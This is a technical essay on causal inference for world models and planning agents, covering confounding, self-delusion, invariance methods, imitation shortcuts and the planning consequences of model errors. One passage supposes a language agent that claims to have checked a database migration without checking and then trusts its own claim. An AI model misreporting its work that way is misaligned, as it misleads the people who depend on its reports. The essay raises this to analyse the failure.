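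An agent that can't see the gauge faces high pressure half the time, whatever it does. The chance of a burst is 0.5 × 20% = 10% if it opens the valve and 0.5 × 80% = 40% if it leaves the valve shut. In the formulas above, the predictor uses P(high | opened) = 0.9, but the planner needs P(high) = 0.5.

A planner that relies on the perfect predictor leaves the valve shut and gets bursts on 40% of shifts, compared with 13% for the operator and 25% for an agent that tosses a coin each time. More shifts of the same kind wouldn't help. The operator takes both actions at both pressures, so missing coverage isn't the problem either. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that missing coverage and hidden confounding are separate failures. For each, Yu constructs two environments with identical logs in which the same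 action has different effects.

Yu's main subject is a popular design for robots in which a model first predicts the future and then infers the action that goes with it. This sounds like planning. But if the model fits the demonstrations perfectly and samples from what it has learned, its action probabilities are

Σ_y P(y | h) P(a | h, y) = P(a | h)

where y is the predicted future. That is exactly what a direct copy of the demonstrator would do. Without the gauge, such an agent opens the valve half the time and gets the coin-tosser's 25%. Predicting the future may still make training more efficient, but the agent never compares what would happen under different actions.

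Yang and colleagues list several remedies for confounding. Developers can record whatever the operator saw, randomise some actions, or build an explicit model of the confounder. They can also measure a stand-in for the hidden variable, though this requires further assumptions. In the boiler example, adding the gauge reading to the log is enough. The predictor then learns the burst rates at each pressure, and a planner without a gauge can average them to get 10% and 40%.

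### Agents that treat their own actions as evidence

An agent that generates its actions from a predictive model can make the boiler mistake at every step. Suppose developers train a sequence model on the operator's records and let it run the boiler by continuing the text. It writes "opened the valve". In the training data, pressure was high 90% of the time when those words appeared, so the model makes its later predictions as if pressure is probably high. But the model chose to open the valve without a gauge reading, so its choice is not evidence about the pressure.

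Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this *self-delusion*. In their minimal example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from the record of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. When the model acts without that knowledge, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize, although the correct probability is one half.

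The error comes from a single factor in Bayes' rule. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the observation that follows. If the model treats its action as ordinary evidence, its updated probabilities are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

but if it treats the action as an intervention, they are

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) describes how the expert's choice depended on θ. An agent inferring θ must include this factor for the expert's actions and leave it out for its own, because it can learn about θ from the effects of its own actions but not from having chosen them.

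Language agents could easily make this mistake. In transcripts of careful engineers, the sentence "I've checked that nothing uses the old column name" nearly always follows a real check. An agent that imitates the transcripts might write the sentence without checking, then predict that the migration will be safe because migrations that follow that sentence in the transcripts usually are.

Dropping the factor correctly requires knowing what causes what. If the prize went into whichever box the player chose, choosing box 1 would be a reason to expect the prize there. The delusion also disappears if the observations already reveal θ, because the action then gives no further information about it. Ortega and colleagues note that many domains have observations rich enough to come close to this. A photograph of the gauge in the agent's context would solve the boiler problem.

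Another solution is to train the agent further on its own behaviour. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) argues that developers can first train on expert records, which teach the parts of a task that need a lot of data, such as the rules of a game, and then remove the delusion with a little training on the agent's own interactions. This works because the agent chooses without the hidden information, so in its own log the valve's burst rates are the true 10% and 40%. But if the data don't record who acted, mixing the expert's and agent's logs in equal parts, with the agent opening the valve half the time, gives rates of 14% and 24%, which are now in the right order but still wrong.

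### Learning how to experiment from records of experiments

Passive data can't always reveal what an action does, but they might still teach an agent how to find out. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue this formally in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. Suppose an expert faces many causal systems. In each one, the expert first sets every variable in turn and watches what changes, then uses the results to reach a goal. The experimenting phase is a fixed routine, so an imitator can easily learn it. After carrying out the routine on a new system, the imitator has all the information the expert would have had, and could in principle choose as well as the expert.

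One experiment used five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. The agent had five steps to experiment before a cue showed which variable to maximise. It was trained only to imitate an expert, on data in which D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test systems, changing D was the main way to change E, and the agent still earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simple rules, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value, or strategies based on correlations alone. To perform this well, the agent had to intervene in the new system rather than only observe it.

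In a version with ten variables, only five mattered in each episode, and a cue marked which ones. The agent learned to test just those five, even for sets of variables that never appeared together in training. Lampinen and colleagues also found that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word, could extend a strategy of experimenting to new cases, given a prompt with a few examples that included explanations and reasoning. In more complex visual tasks, written explanations helped agents generalise even from training data in which the possible causes always occurred together.

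These results undercut the claim that passive training can't produce causal competence. But in the simple causal systems, they don't show an agent overcoming a confounder, because the expert had no private information. It worked out each system from experiments that the imitator could also see.

The strategy also assumes that experiments are harmless. Setting every variable in turn is fine in a simulated system with five variables. But an agent that learned by opening and shutting the valve to compare the results would burst some boilers, and one that tested migrations on a live database would learn which ones break billing only after they had broken it.

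### When the logged action never varies

Even with no confounder, a log may not contain enough variation to separate the effect of an action from the effect of the state that prompted it. Let z be how far a tank's temperature is above its target, and let a be the setting of a control knob. The logged controller always sets a = 0.5z. Consider two models of the next temperature:

z′ = 0.5z + 0.4a

z′ = 0.9z − 0.4a

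Substituting a = 0.5z gives z′ = 0.7z in both models, so they make the same prediction for every entry in the log. But turning the knob up heats the tank in the first model and cools it in the second. Suppose z = 1, the second model is true, and a planner uses the first. The planner sets a = −1.25, expecting the temperature to return to target, but the tank heats to z′ = 1.4.

The model z′ = (0.7 − 0.5b)z + ba fits the log perfectly for every value of b, including b = 0, where its prediction does not depend on the action.

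If the controller's actions include a little random noise, then a = 0.5z + ση, where η is noise with variance 1. A model whose b is off by e, with its coefficient on z adjusted to compensate as above, makes forecasts that are wrong by e(a − 0.5z) = eση. This adds e²σ² on average to its squared error on the log. If a planner instead tries actions that vary around 0.5z with variance 1, the added squared error averages e², which is 1/σ² times as large. For the two models above, e = 0.8. With σ = 0.1, confusing heating with cooling adds only 0.0064 to the training loss but 0.64 to the squared error on the planner's actions.

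### Recovering the state and the action's effect together

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, extend this analysis to models that must also recover the state from observations. Klindt and colleagues had shown when an encoder recovers the state without considering actions. In the new setting, the hidden state follows

z′ = Az + Ba + noise

where A and B are unknown matrices, and the model sees only x = g(z), with g an unknown function that loses no information. The encoder f and predictor F together minimise

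E‖f(x′) − F(f(x), a)‖²

with the encodings constrained to a standard Gaussian distribution, as in LeJEPA. Whether this recovers the truth depends on two quantities, which the paper calls margins.

The *representation margin* concerns the state. Each direction of the next state has variance 1, and the current state and action predict some share of it. This share is λ_max in the most predictable direction and λ_min in the least predictable one. For a nonlinear feature, such as the square of a state variable, the predictable share is at most λ_max², so the margin is defined as λ_min − λ_max². With shares of 0.6 and 0.5, the margin is 0.14, and every true state direction is easier to predict than any nonlinear feature. With shares of 0.6 and 0.3, the margin is −0.06, and a nonlinear feature of the more predictable direction might be easier to predict than the other true direction.

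The *transition margin* is the smallest variance that the action has in any direction once the state is fixed. In the tank example, it is σ².

If both margins are positive, every model that reaches the minimum loss recovers the state up to a rotation Q (possibly with a reflection), and its predictor satisfies

F(Qz, a) = Q(Az + Ba)

for every state and every action, including actions that are extremely rare in the log. This is about as strong a result as one could hope for from prediction alone. The model has learned what each action does on average, not just what usually followed it.

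A trained model never quite reaches the minimum error, though. Zhang, Guan and colleagues prove that for any δ > 0 there is a model whose average squared error exceeds the minimum by only δ on the logged actions, but whose error on alternative actions is δ divided by the transition margin, which is δ/σ² for a behaviour policy with exploration noise σ. At σ = 0.1, a model with an excess error of 0.001 on the log can have an error of 0.1 on the alternatives. At σ = 0, the log places no limit on that error. The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that training will find it, and it doesn't rule out models that do worse.

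The researchers trained models in a world with two-dimensional states and actions, using 100,000 transitions per run and four ways of distorting the state into an observation. They raised σ from 0 to 1 while keeping the overall spread of actions constant, so that only the share of the action not explained by the state changed. At σ = 0, the models accurately predicted the results of the logged actions but made large errors on alternative actions, and they couldn't separate the effect of the state from that of the action. Both problems shrank as σ rose. The encoder recovered the state well throughout, so poor state recovery can't explain the errors.

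They then gave the models to a planner, which chose among 210 six-step action sequences by comparing each one's predicted endpoint with a goal. For each goal, one of the sequences reached it exactly, so a planner with a perfect model would have reached it too. With low σ, the chosen sequence could end far from where the model predicted. The average distance from the goal fell sharply as σ rose and was almost zero at high σ.

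The assumptions are strong. The dynamics are linear, the states and actions are Gaussian, and each observation contains the whole state, which rules out a hidden pressure gauge. The recovery theorem also assumes unlimited data and describes only the average next state, which can hide a small chance of disaster. Gaussian noise gives every action some probability, but software agents choose among discrete commands. If nobody ever ran a particular command, the data doesn't cover it, however much the other commands vary.

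### Models that predict the expert instead of the action

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, looked for the same problem in larger world models trained on demonstrations of simulated robot tasks. In one of these tasks, Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. When the robot is far from the block, the expert nearly always moves towards it. A model can therefore predict the next image well from the current one, without using the action. In that case it learns the average over the expert's choices,

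P(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

where π is the expert's policy. The model still takes an action as an input, but the action barely affects its forecasts.

To test for this, Nam and colleagues held the state fixed, replaced the logged action with alternatives from a fixed set, and measured how much the model's internal representation changed. In all four training tasks, the model was less sensitive to the action where the expert's behaviour was most predictable. In a two-room navigation task, for example, the predictable behaviour was heading for the gap between the rooms. Low sensitivity doesn't prove that a forecast is wrong, as the researchers point out, but we would expect it from a model that had partly learned to predict the expert.

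They also built eight new tasks in which every position and action is familiar from training but many of the combinations are rare. The table gives planning success for five of them and for the two training tasks they come from. LeWM and the Sensorimotor World Model both learn from images. The last two columns are for a model that receives the true positions and angles, and they include its prediction error five steps ahead, relative to the error on its training task.

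| Task | LeWM | Sensorimotor World Model | Model given the true state | Its relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (training task) | 85% | 85% | 93% | 1 |
| Move to a corner without touching the block | 27% | 85% | 100% | 1.2 |
| Push the block away from the target | 57% | 51% | 81% | 52 |
| Lay the block across the target | 46% | 32% | 71% | 476 |
| Insert a peg (training task) | 27% | 70% | 74% | 1 |
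| Move around the box without touching the peg | 28% | 74% | 92% | 1.5 |
| Pull the peg out | 6% | 24% | 17% | 54 |

The model with the true state worked well when the robot moved freely, but did worse whenever the robot had to push or pull something. Nam and colleagues attribute this to how an action's effect depends on the state. In free space, a command to move left has much the same effect everywhere, so a model can learn it in one place and apply it elsewhere. During contact, the effect depends on exactly how the gripper and the object meet, and the expert's data may not include the relevant arrangement. The figure of 476 exaggerates the problem because the error on the training task was only 0.000005, but planning success still fell considerably.

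LeWM's failure to avoid the block probably has a different cause, at least in part. The model with the true state did this task perfectly, which suggests that LeWM encoded unfamiliar images poorly. The Sensorimotor World Model did much better on this task. It uses nearly the same architecture but is also trained to infer the action from two successive states, which encourages the encoder to preserve whatever actions change. This extra training didn't help with pushing the block to new places, where the model's success fell at least as much as LeWM's.

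Nam and colleagues argue that training data shouldn't need to cover every combination of state and action, which is infeasible in a large environment. If each part of the next state depends on only a few parts of the current state and action, the data need to cover only the combinations within each of those small groups of inputs. For example, ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 possible states, but if each fact's next value depends on three yes-or-no inputs, there are only 10 × 8 = 80 local cases to learn. Nam and colleagues prove that a model that has learned every local rule makes only small errors on new combinations, provided that every local case in them appeared in its training data. If its largest error on rule k is εₖ, its total error is at most √(Σ εₖ²).

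In the migration example, a model might never have seen this database but have seen other services fail after somebody renamed a column they used. If it has learned that renaming a column breaks the services that use it, it can predict the billing failure. The proposition assumes that the model has already learned the local rules and can tell which ones apply, for instance by recognizing whether the gripper is touching the block. The benchmark didn't test a method for doing either, so the proposal remains a target for future methods.

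### What exploration and failed attempts add

Randomising actions deals with both confounding and coverage. If the boiler's operator chose the valve setting by coin flip on 200 shifts, about 10 of the 100 shifts with an open valve and 40 of the 100 with a shut valve would end in a burst. This gap is about five times its standard error, so it would be clear that opening the valve leads to fewer bursts. But there would be about 50 bursts in total, compared with 26 over 200 shifts under the operator's usual judgement.

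Small variations disrupt control less when the action is a matter of degree. The amplification factor is 1/σ², so raising σ from 0.1 to 0.3 reduces the factor from 100 to about 11. Most of the benefit comes well before the controller's behaviour is random. Sometimes a single trial is enough. Yu constructs a family of two-action problems in which one informative intervention makes it possible to choose perfectly, while no number of demonstrations alone can guarantee a good choice.

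Failed attempts include cases that competent behaviour leaves out, such as the impossible actions that helped Núñez-Molina and colleagues' networks learn planning rules. A world model may learn more about the effects of mistakes from a beginner's log than from an expert's, provided the beginner's log also records what the beginner could see.

A failure can even carry information about actions the agent didn't take. Suppose a boat heads east and ends up three metres further south than its world model predicted. An unseen current probably pushed it, and would have pushed it about as far south on another heading. *Counterfactual World Models* turns this into a formula:

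estimated outcome of a′ = observed outcome + (forecast for a′ − forecast for a)

On four simulators, this correction raised the share of variance explained in the true counterfactual outcomes from 38–46% to 86–96%, without retraining the world models. The correction requires the disturbance to act separately from the command, as a current does. A worn motor that delivers only part of each command violates this requirement, and a collision can too. Whether the requirement holds can't be confirmed from logged transitions, because two systems may have identical outcome frequencies for every action and still differ in what would have happened on a particular occasion.

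Developers can directly test whether a model predicts the effects of interventions by saving a state, running several different actions from it, and comparing the results with the model's forecasts. Yu and colleagues found that such tests are largely absent from recent work on generative world models for robots. The tests are rarely possible on a live system, and nobody should use one to try the actions that matter most to safety, such as deleting the only copy of a database. Evidence about those actions has to come from test servers, simulators or written accounts of other people's accidents, and it helps only if the actions have the same effects where the agent will work.

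## Learning from what stays constant across environments

Comparing data from several environments can show which relations are likely to hold in a new one. A cause usually keeps producing its effect when the surroundings change, while an accidental correlation often weakens or reverses. A relation that stays the same across environments is called *invariant*.

### Traffic, load and a gauge

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a standard example with three variables. Theirs are abstract, but suppose that X₁ is how far the traffic to a server is above normal, Y is the server's load, and X₂ is the reading on a load gauge. Traffic causes load, and load causes the reading:

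X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

Let σ² be 1 on a quiet test server and 10 on the busy live one. The best straight-line prediction of load from traffic has a slope of 1 on both servers. The slope for predicting load from the gauge is 2σ²/(2σ² + 1), which is 0.67 on the test server and 0.95 on the live one. A model that uses both inputs should give traffic a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and the gauge a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). Both weights are 0.5 on the test server, but on the live one they are 0.09 for traffic and 0.91 for the gauge.

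Only the model that uses traffic alone has the same slope on both servers, but adding the gauge cuts the average squared error on the live server from 10 to 0.91. Training on prediction error therefore favors a model that relies on the gauge. Such a model works well until the gauge sticks, or until a planner tries to reduce the load by resetting the gauge.

### Testing every set of variables

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a procedure for finding the direct causes of Y:

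1. List every subset of the candidate variables, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, test whether the same regression, with the same spread of errors, fits Y in all environments.
3. Discard the subsets that fail.
4. Report the variables that appear in every remaining subset.

A variation on the example shows why step 4 is needed. Suppose the noise in Y has variance 1 on both servers and only the traffic varies more on the live one. The empty subset fails because the load varies more on the live server. The gauge alone fails because its slope changes from 0.67 to 0.92. Traffic alone passes. Traffic and the gauge together also pass, because the best prediction from both is their average on either server. Step 4 keeps traffic, which is in both passing subsets, and drops the gauge, which is in only one. A predictor can therefore be invariant across the available environments and still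 use a variable that isn't a cause.

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, with at least 95% probability every variable the procedure reports is a direct cause. This holds because the true set of causes passes its test with that probability, and when it passes, step 4 can't report anything outside it. The procedure can still miss causes. For example, with only one environment, the empty subset passes and the procedure reports nothing.

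Engineers with only one long log can split it into environments, for instance by month. The variable they split on must not be an effect of Y. Splitting by whether billing later failed, for example, could make a stable relation look unstable.

The guarantee holds only if the mechanism that produces Y stays the same across environments. In the original example, the noise in Y also varies, so all four subsets fail and the procedure finds no causes. The procedure also has to consider all 2ᵖ subsets of p variables, which is over a million for p = 20.

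### Training a network to find invariant features

Images and terminal text don't come with a list of meaningful variables to test. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed *invariant risk minimisation*, which learns a representation Φ of the input along with a predictor w that uses it. If Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, the ideal objective is

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must be the best predictor on top of Φ in every environment

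This is hard to optimise, so the practical version fixes w at the number 1 and adds a penalty with strength λ:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ (dRₑ(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The penalty is positive if multiplying all the predictions by some constant would reduce the loss in that environment. Suppose a model predicts the load as 0.95 times the gauge reading. This is the best slope on the live server. On the test server, multiplying the predictions by 0.7 would improve them, so the penalty there is positive. The penalty is zero for a model that predicts the load from traffic alone, with a slope of 1.

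Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on coloured images of handwritten digits. They labelled each image by whether its digit was below five, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. With plain training, the network reached 87% accuracy on the training images and 17% on the test images, because it mostly used colour. With the invariant method, it scored 71% and 67%, close to the 73% test accuracy of a network given the images in grey.

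This success depends on having enough environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that in a linear setting the method finds the right predictor if there are more training environments than dimensions of unstable features. With fewer, it relies on unstable features, because it can blend them into one feature that happens to have the same relation to the label in every training environment. Each environment adds one equation the blend must satisfy and each feature adds one unknown, so three environments can't rule out every blend of ten features. For nonlinear networks, the paper also constructs a predictor that looks almost ideal in training but behaves like one trained the ordinary way in sufficiently different environments.

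The practical penalty is also weaker than the ideal objective. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two yes-or-no signals. Suppose they indicate whether a plan is safe. The first is right 90% of the time in every environment. The second is right 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. The table compares each method's squared-error loss in the test environment and the probability of safety its predictions imply when both signals indicate safety.

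| Method | Test loss | Implied chance that the plan is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal invariant objective | 0.18 | 90% |
| Plain training | 0.28 | 97% |
| Practical invariant objective | 0.38 | 98% |

The true chance in the test environment is 50%. A planner that accepts a 5% risk would reject the plan if it used the ideal method, but accept it if it used the practical method or plain training. The practical method does worse than plain training because its penalty checks only whether one multiplier suits all the predictions in an environment. The ideal method requires each separate prediction to be right on average in every environment.

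Kamath and colleagues also cite a 2021 benchmark comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the inventors of invariant risk minimisation. It found that standard training, with modern networks and data augmentation, generalised to new environments as well as the best specialised methods.

One reply is that the method needs environments that overlap. Kamath and colleagues point out that the environments in Rosenfeld's nonlinear example barely overlap, so a network can memorise each one separately. They also cite later work arguing that invariance training has an advantage only when the overlap is large. Arjovsky and colleagues had earlier suggested that plain training often does well because people label most image datasets by looking at the images, so the image causes the label, and that relation tends to be stable.

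Next-state prediction also runs from cause to effect, since the current state and action produce the next state. If a model's input includes the whole state and its training data cover every case, ordinary training recovers the transition function and invariance adds nothing. Invariance could help when the data cover only some states, or when observations contain irrelevant details that vary between environments.

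### Invariant states and sparse dynamics

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) deals with irrelevant details in an agent's observations. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of an agent's task, made up of states, actions, a transition function and rewards. In a family of *block MDPs*, the environments share all of these but produce different observations, and each observation is enough to determine the state. For a dishwashing robot, kitchens that differ only in their wallpaper form such a family.

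Under certain assumptions about how the environments differ, an agent can provably describe every environment using only the variables that influence the reward, directly or through later states. Variables with an indirect influence matter because the agent has to plan ahead. When an agent balances a pole on a cart, for example, the reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but their speeds help determine what the position and angle will be a moment later.

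Even a good description can fail in unfamiliar states. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues bound the average prediction error in a new environment by δ + 2LW. Here δ is the error in training, L measures how sharply the dynamics respond to changes in the state, and W measures how far the distribution of states has moved.

Keeping only what influences the reward is also risky for safety. If the reward covers tidying the database but not billing, the agent may discard the billing service as irrelevant. The method in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by keeping every variable that the agent can change, along with those that affect what its actions do. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a successor to this method that drops variables a particular task doesn't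 need, which makes the description smaller but brings back the risk.

Wang and colleagues' method also learns which variables affect which. Most world models are *dense*, meaning that they predict each variable from all the others. Suppose a room has two doors and a clock. A dense model may predict door A badly at an hour it has never seen, even though the clock has no effect on the door. To decide whether variable i affects the next value of variable j, Wang and colleagues measure how much worse the prediction becomes without i:

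E[ log p(s′ⱼ | s, a) − log p(s′ⱼ | s without sᵢ, a) ]

If the result is above a small threshold, the model keeps the link. One such test per link is provably enough if the model's input includes the whole state, no variable duplicates information in others, and the variables change independently of each other given the current state and action. In simulated chemistry and object-handling tasks, the model was about as accurate in unfamiliar states as in familiar ones, whereas the accuracy of dense models fell by 60–90% in some complex environments.

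The test can't make up for missing coverage, though. In the earlier example of a tank whose controller always sets the knob to half the temperature deviation, removing the knob from the inputs doesn't make the predictions worse, so someone relying on the test would conclude that the knob does nothing.

Kori and Russo note that the method also needs meaningful variables to start from. An encoder that mixes these variables, as in the earlier cup-and-knife example, hides the sparse structure. In *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026) instead train a module that arranges a world model's learned variables into a causal graph. To test it, they change the state of a simulated three-body gravitational system and have the model pick the resulting observation from a set of candidates. In one set-up, adding the module raised the success rate from 11% to 41%. However,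 the module's training can use the simulator's true states, so some of the gain may come from this extra information.

State variables may also be more densely linked than these methods assume. *Dynamic Sparsity* (Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2026) examined the exact dynamics of eight simulated robot tasks. In four of them, every state variable affected every other at some point. In the other four, only 5–19% of the possible links were always absent. Many links were absent part of the time, however, especially when the robot wasn't touching anything. A model with one fixed graph misses these changes. This matches Nam and colleagues' finding that world models failed at contact.

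### A driver that waits for the brake light

An agent that learns by imitation also faces a change of environment when it takes over from the expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If a human driver brakes for two seconds at a time and a camera records ten frames per second, the light is already on in 19 of every 20 braking frames. A network can therefore imitate the driver almost perfectly by braking whenever the light is on. When the network drives by itself, the light never comes on and the car never brakes. Masking the dashboard removes this shortcut, so the network learns to brake for pedestrians instead.

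Information about the past can have the same effect, because it reveals the driver's previous actions. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier study that trained two networks to drive in a realistic video game. The networks were identical except that one also received the car's recent path.

| | Error measure on held-out driving data (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
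|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the recent path | 0.83 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without it | 0.99 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The network with more information predicted the demonstrations better but drove worse. More demonstrations of the same kind may not fix this, because the shortcut it learned works in those too.

De Haan and colleagues use experiments to find which inputs cause the expert's actions. With n input variables, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They train one network on randomly masked inputs so that it can act on any of these sets. They then either run the network in the environment with different sets and compare the rewards, or have the expert choose actions in the states where the network's actions differ most between sets.

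They tested this on two control tasks and three Atari games, after adding the previous action to the inputs as a distraction. In the control tasks, a few dozen trial runs were enough to identify the true causes, and the agent then performed nearly as well as one that had never seen the distraction. Trial runs also helped in all three games, but expert answers didn't. The method worked less well when the researchers mixed the input variables by rotating them, for the same reason that a rotated encoding hides sparse links.

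Trial runs can be dangerous, because ruling out a policy that waits for the brake light before braking requires letting it drive. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, propose a safer experiment that varies only the state in which a demonstration begins. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a variable that influences the expert. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to direct the network's attention to the relevant parts of an image.

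None of these has become a general solution. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews cases such as robots that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. It concludes that most fixes address a single case, and that nobody has shown that any transfers to another. The one general remedy it mentions is to keep consulting the expert while the agent acts, which is expensive. The problem also affects how agents learn what people want. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments in which robots learned the wrong reward from human preferences, even with many comparisons.

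### When the mechanism itself changes

Sometimes an effect varies between environments because the mechanism differs. For example, pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked. A method that keeps only invariant relations could discard pushing as a cause, even though pushing is how the door opens. If the data include whether the door is locked, pushing and the lock together predict the outcome in every environment, but without that information, no set of recorded variables has the same relation to the outcome everywhere. Similarly, renaming a column breaks billing only where the billing code still uses the old name.

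*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the door example to argue for models that switch between causal graphs. Its agent sorts situations into types, learns a graph for each, and earns a reward for exploring where it is least sure which links exist. In one simulated chemistry test with unfamiliar states, it predicted 63% of outcomes correctly, compared with 36% for Wang and colleagues' single graph. An earlier method that also switches graphs scored 58%, and the five-point difference is well within the variation between runs. The exploration reward would be hazardous on a live server because it would favour the commands whose effects the agent understands least.

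A person who knows which mechanisms differ can combine old and new data without such exploration. *Transport* is the name for this kind of inference, and it starts from a causal graph with a mark on every variable whose mechanism may differ in the new environment. Take the boiler from earlier, which bursts at high pressure with a probability of 20% if the relief valve is open and 80% if it is shut. Suppose a second plant has an identical boiler, but its pressure is high on only 10% of shifts. The mark goes on pressure, and the burst rates at each pressure carry over:

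P_new(burst | do(a)) = Σ P_old(burst | do(a), pressure) P_new(pressure)

This gives a 2% chance of a burst with the valve open and 8% with it shut, compared with 10% and 40% at the first plant. The second plant only has to measure how often its pressure is high, and can learn what the valve does without bursting any boilers. If the second plant has a different type of valve, the mark also goes on bursts, and the old rates no longer apply.

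Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, extend this to agents that learn from several logs, which may each have hidden confounders. An agent may be able to learn about a mechanism from one log when it is obscured in another. Their method works out a range of plausible effects in the new environment and chooses the policy with the best worst case within that range. They prove limits on how far this policy can fall short of the best one, and simulations support the approach. The guarantees assume that the marks are in the right places, so if someone replaced the valve without telling the modellers, the worst case could be too optimistic.

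## Which model errors make a plan unsafe

A trained world model always makes some errors, even when its data had good coverage and no confounders. How dangerous an error is depends on which fact it concerns, how far ahead the planner looks, and whether the error makes a bad plan look good. Average prediction error doesn't measure any of these.

### Equal error, unequal plans

In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) studied a world small enough to let them control each error separately. An agent on an 8 × 8 grid has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them matter for the task: the positions of the agent and the key (two numbers each), whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six, which include a colour and the positions of two moving objects, affect nothing.

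The researchers made most of their models by adding random noise to the true transition function's predictions at every step, rather than by training. They set the noise level separately for the relevant and irrelevant numbers. Eight levels for the relevant numbers and six for the irrelevant ones gave 48 models. The same planner then used each model to search all sequences of four actions, replanning after every step.

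| Model | Total error | Error on relevant numbers | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise on irrelevant numbers only | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise mainly on relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.234 | 37% |

The last two models differ by less than 1% in total error but by 60 points in success. Across the 48 models, success had a rank correlation of only −0.32 with total error, but −0.98 with error on the relevant numbers. The researchers weighted each number by how much changing it would alter the value of the state, but in a set of 24 models an unweighted list of the relevant numbers worked equally well.

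This result follows partly from the design. The planner scored predicted states using only the six relevant numbers, so noise in the others couldn't affect its choice. If a planner also used irrelevant details in its scoring, they could lead to a worse choice.

Relevance also depends on the task. In a second task, the colour determined which of two squares was the goal and which was a hazard. Noise on the colour had been harmless in the first task, but a model with that noise now succeeded only 82% of the time. A model with similar noise on a number that was still irrelevant stayed at 97%, even though its total error was slightly higher. A safety rule can change what is relevant in the same way.

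Measuring a model's error only on the relevant numbers can still fail to reveal that it mispredicts a rare event. One network learned from 12,000 random moves, in which the agent seldom picked up the key. When the planner imagined picking it up, the network predicted a value of 0.19 for "carrying the key", but the door opens only above 0.5. The planner therefore predicted that every plan through the door would fail, and the agent never reached the goal. Yet the network's total error was no higher than that of noisy models with which the agent succeeded 97% of the time. This agent only wandered around the first room, but if a model underpredicted a rare disaster in the same way, the planner would not reject a plan that causes it.

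The seven trained networks in the main comparison also show that a low relevant error isn't enough. The network with the lowest relevant error was trained on only the six relevant numbers, and it reached the goal in only 4% of episodes because its longer forecasts drifted away from anything in its training data. Wang, Fan and Huang recommend measuring errors on critical events separately. That requires knowing which events are critical, and their attempt to estimate relevance from data failed.

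### How errors grow over a rollout

To look several steps ahead, a planner feeds each prediction back into the model as the next input, which is called a *rollout*. An error at one step therefore becomes part of the starting point for the next. If each step has an independent chance ε of being wrong, and errors never cancel, the chance that a t-step rollout is completely right is

(1 − ε)ᵗ

With ε = 2%, this is 67% after 20 steps and 36% after 50.

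When states are continuous, how fast errors grow depends on the system. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by b and adds 0.01. After 20 steps, the total error is about 0.05 if b = 0.8, but about 1.9 if b = 1.2. A ball settling in a bowl damps errors, as in the first case, while a pencil balanced on its point amplifies them. Song and Cai prove more generally that, in systems of linked services, the accumulated error stays bounded if the links damp disturbances overall and can grow without limit if they amplify them.

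In models that work on images, errors can also spread between the encoder, predictor and decoder that produce each forecast. Hansen and Wang (2026) point out in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* that the later stages amplify a mistake made by an earlier one.

In the key-and-door world, noise on the relevant numbers did more harm the deeper the planner searched, while noise on the irrelevant numbers did none at any depth. Planning less far ahead therefore reduces the harm from errors in the relevant numbers. But a planner that looks only an hour ahead will miss any failure that happens later, such as a billing job that fails overnight.

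### Planners that find the model's mistakes

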